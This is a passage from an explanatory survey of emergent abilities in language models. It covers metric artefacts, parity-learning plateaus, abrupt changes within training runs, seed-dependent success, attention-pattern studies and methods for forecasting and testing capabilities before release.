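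Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and p rises smoothly with model size. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all L digits are right, so the expected score is p^L. For five digits:

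| chance that a digit is right | exact-match accuracy | average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls in proportion to the per-digit improvement, while the middle column stays near zero and then climbs. Small tests exaggerate this effect. On a test of 100 problems, the model in the first row would get every problem wrong 78% of the time.

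Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump even when answers are short. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question, its accuracy rises from 0% to 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abrupt gains depend on the choice of metric, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped, but the number of wrong tokens (the units of text a model processes) fell smoothly on the same outputs. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice grading. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and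 the probability assigned to the right answer.

The 92% figure would be stronger evidence with a baseline for how often each metric is used, because popular metrics would account for most of the claims anyway. The tests on fixed outputs are more convincing because only the scoring changed.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation because they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise, and because jumps also occurred on classification tasks with short answers. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some published cases of emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

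Others found abrupt gains that persisted under a smoother metric. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw a threshold on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored the models by probability. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the metric argument did not fully explain away emergence, and the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

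### Why a smoother metric leaves the parity plateau in place

The metric argument assumes that the loss on the task falls smoothly with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues support this with scaling laws, but these describe the average loss over all text, which can hide a flat loss on one skill. On a parity, the loss itself is flat until the network finds S, because before then it does no better than guessing the one-bit answer. Scoring its probabilities instead of its decisions therefore reveals almost nothing during this time, but measurements of its weights do show change.

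The disjoint-PolyNet allows a precise comparison with exact-match scoring. With four blocks of 100 bits, each block's sum has the right sign 58% of the time after three quarters of the training time, but the product of the four sums has the right sign only 50.03% of the time. As in five-digit addition, small gains on the parts produce almost no gain in the combined result. But someone testing addition can score each digit, whereas the four signs are internal to the parity network and never appear in its answer.

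More test data would help in principle, as it did for GPT-3. But distinguishing 50.03% accuracy from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about ten million test examples, and that number grows roughly as the fourth power of the block length.

### Sudden changes within a training run

To find out whether language models have plateaus like this, researchers have to follow a single model through training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an early study of this kind by Olsson and co-authors, who examined 34 Transformers. In every model with more than one layer, the reduction in loss from earlier text in the context rose abruptly, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

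In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and co-authors linked an abrupt gain in BERT's grammatical ability to a specific attention pattern. They trained the model with three random seeds. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, the loss dropped steeply and some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The changes were also sudden on continuous metrics.

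They also added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. When they kept this penalty throughout training, the structure did not form and the grammatical ability did not emerge. This is good evidence that the internal change was necessary for the later gain.

BERT differed from a parity network, however, in that its loss began to fall as the structure formed, and only its performance on the grammar test lagged behind. The structure also competed with other useful strategies, whereas a network that learns one parity from fresh examples has no useful alternative. When the researchers suppressed the structure for just the first 3,000 steps, the model was better at 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training.

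BERT's loss showed no visible drop during most of training, but smaller drops may have occurred then. Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for such drops by splitting each example's loss into the parts due to movement along different directions in weight space. They tested this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers, where one problem may need several skills and its total loss combines the drops from learning each. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, and grouping them by the split curves also showed when the model learned to carry.

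### Luck at the threshold

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that succeeded and one for those that failed.

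As the models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. The successful cluster first appeared at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, so there was a minimum size. But successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes, so a typical scaling curve jumped well above the minimum size at which the ability could be learned.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory trains one model at each of five sizes, and that the chances of success from smallest to largest are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The published curve will show a single jump from failure to success about 57% of the time, and the jump can occur between any two neighbouring sizes. About 41% of the time, some larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

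Zhao and colleagues then worked with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they randomized the final attention layer and the output layer and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero.
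- With 10%, the runs split between near zero and at least 25%, the score for random guessing among four options.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above chance in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. The split also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001), so the scoring rule did not cause it.

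The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, not in whether it knew the subjects. The experiment therefore shows that a partly reset model can learn a simple skill either fully or not at all, depending on chance. It does not establish how knowledge or reasoning arises in a full training run. The result still closely resembles parity learning, because near the success frontier the starting weights determine whether a network finds S.

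### Attention patterns as the missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. They used checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, to record when the model's most likely next token first became the correct one. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence that had already appeared once in the same text.

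Some of the small models never learned to do this. All ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did, at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

To see what had changed, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced its attention patterns with those from the checkpoint after it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain, with all the other weights unchanged. The earlier model could therefore already use the right information once its attention was directed there. The result also held for two other tasks, completing a pattern and working out which person in a sentence receives an object.

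The evidence has some weaknesses. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads because they raised the correct probability most on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. A probability plotted on a linear scale can also look flat while it rises from 0.001 to 0.01, a tenfold gain that would show up in the loss. The tasks are also elementary, and the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

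In the same study, a one-layer Transformer with eight heads read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. The three input bits that determined each output stayed fixed throughout a run. The total loss fell in steps, each corresponding to one output bit, whose loss dropped as one or more heads learned to attend to the right three inputs. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct positions from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost at once.

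They then varied the number of relevant bits and trained each model for 10,000 steps. With 16 inputs, parities of about eight bits were the hardest. With 32 inputs, the models learned almost nothing except parities of one bit or of all 32. The difficulty roughly follows the number of possible sets of relevant bits, which peaks when half the inputs are relevant (12,870 sets of eight bits out of 16, and 601 million sets of 16 out of 32).

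More attention heads lowered the final loss, and Baherwani and colleagues hypothesize that each head searches for the pattern independently. In the parity experiments with fresh examples, however, adding neurons shortened training far less than it would have if the neurons had searched independently.

### How far the parity analogy reaches

The parity results show that a network can be learning even while its output is flat. They also show that modest increases in steps, width or data can take a network from chance to near-perfect accuracy with the same method. The language model studies contain examples of both. Training runs that differ only in their random seed end up in separate clusters, and in the Pythia models a small internal change enabled an ability that the rest of the network could already support.

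Parities are an extreme case, though, because the parity of any incomplete guess at S is uncorrelated with the label. Most language tasks probably give some credit for partial solutions. On BIG-Bench's checkmate-in-one task, models improved suddenly with size, but *Sudden Drops in the Loss* recounts that the same models had been getting steadily better at proposing legal moves, which is a prerequisite. Legal moves are like the lower-order terms in a staircase target, because learning them lowers the training loss before the model can find the mate. Induction also develops in stages, and the head that attends to the previous token forms well before the ability appears.

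Pretraining also mixes many tasks. A feature that is not yet useful for one ability may develop because it helps with another, and the model can then use it for the first ability later. This can shorten the search for a solution, or it can delay the ability until the feature develops, for reasons unrelated to the ability's own difficulty. The parity results on several tasks don't cover either case, because those tasks share no parts.

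No one has yet shown that any particular language ability requires a parity-like search. Showing this would require identifying the parts of the mechanism and demonstrating that the loss falls only when all of them are present. The Pythia experiments are partial evidence against such a search, because correcting more heads raised the probability of the correct token further. But the researchers corrected the heads just before the jump, when most of the mechanism may already have been in place. Repeating the test much earlier in training would be more informative.

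### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If the choice of metric fully explained abrupt gains, forecasting them would mainly require choosing a smooth score and extrapolating it. In their summary of the dispute, Naidu and colleagues report that several later studies predicted the abilities of large models from small ones in this way. The method does not help when the smooth score is also flat.

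Snell and colleagues addressed that harder case by finetuning, which means training a finished or partly trained model further on examples of one task. They found that finetuning moves the threshold towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. Their method has four steps:

- Take many checkpoints of a small model that performs at chance on the task, and finetune each on different amounts of data D.
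- Plot accuracy against the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and fit a line that is flat down to a loss E and then rises.
- Fit E as a function of the data, using the formula E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.
- Set D to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt, which gives the predicted threshold without finetuning.

They fitted the formula on OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters and tested it on the versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true one. The table shows how much more training computation the first successful models needed than the best model used for the forecast.

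| Task | Computation ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

This improves on having no method, but the margin of error is wide. In another experiment, on a hard coding test, the researchers forecast a threshold 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to almost a threefold error in model size. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta never trained the larger model. Snell and colleagues also note that, on tasks where models already perform above chance, others have accurately predicted performance at 1,000 times the computation.

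Snell and colleagues do not know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that is under way. Work on parities suggests how to distinguish the two. In the disjoint-PolyNet, the training still needed falls steadily throughout the plateau, so a checkpoint taken after 75% of the training time needs only a quarter as much further training as the starting network. If finetuning speeds up a change of this kind, the task data needed to reach a given accuracy would fall gradually from one checkpoint to the next. If it brings out an existing ability, a few examples would be enough once the mechanism had formed. Snell and colleagues' smallest useful datasets often had a few hundred examples, too few for gradient descent to learn a hard parity from scratch, so the models had probably already acquired much of what they needed.

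Measurements of a network's internals, such as Howe's for induction, can predict when an ability will emerge in an individual run. Howe limits his claim to small models and to abilities with a known precursor. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, which uses simpler proxy tasks whose results correlate with the later ability. The study it reviews found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

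Scores from successive commercial models can't show whether any model's ability stayed flat and then jumped within a training run. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from below 1% to above 60% within six months, and the two scores belong to different models from different companies. The rise would show only how quickly a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to mostly solved.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. Post-training often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently.

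### Testing models before release

A score of zero is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly when the task has many steps. If a model completes each of ten steps correctly 60% of the time, it finishes the whole task 0.6% of the time, and 100 attempts will all fail in about half of cases. If it completes each step correctly 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task 35% of the time. Scoring the intermediate steps would show this improvement early, and it takes little extra work once the test exists.

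When the model's accuracy on the individual steps is also at chance, testers can finetune it on the task and see how many examples it needs. Snell and colleagues' results imply that this test can detect an approaching ability when ordinary prompting cannot. Testers would need to repeat it as training computation grows. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the method worked only about a twofold increase in computation ahead of the threshold, so a developer who ran it once per fourfold increase would have missed the thresholds on both tasks.

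Random variation between runs is harder to deal with, because a developer usually trains only one model at the largest size. If an ability appears in 30% of runs, three smaller trial runs will all lack it about a third of the time. The developer then has to test the final model itself, and several of its checkpoints if possible, to find out whether it has the ability.

Monitoring the weights is less practical at present. The largest weight change in a parity network is informative because the network has only one thing to learn, but a language model's weights change constantly for many reasons, so an evaluator needs to know which change to look for. In the Pythia models, researchers identified the decisive attention patterns only by comparing the checkpoints on either side of the jump.
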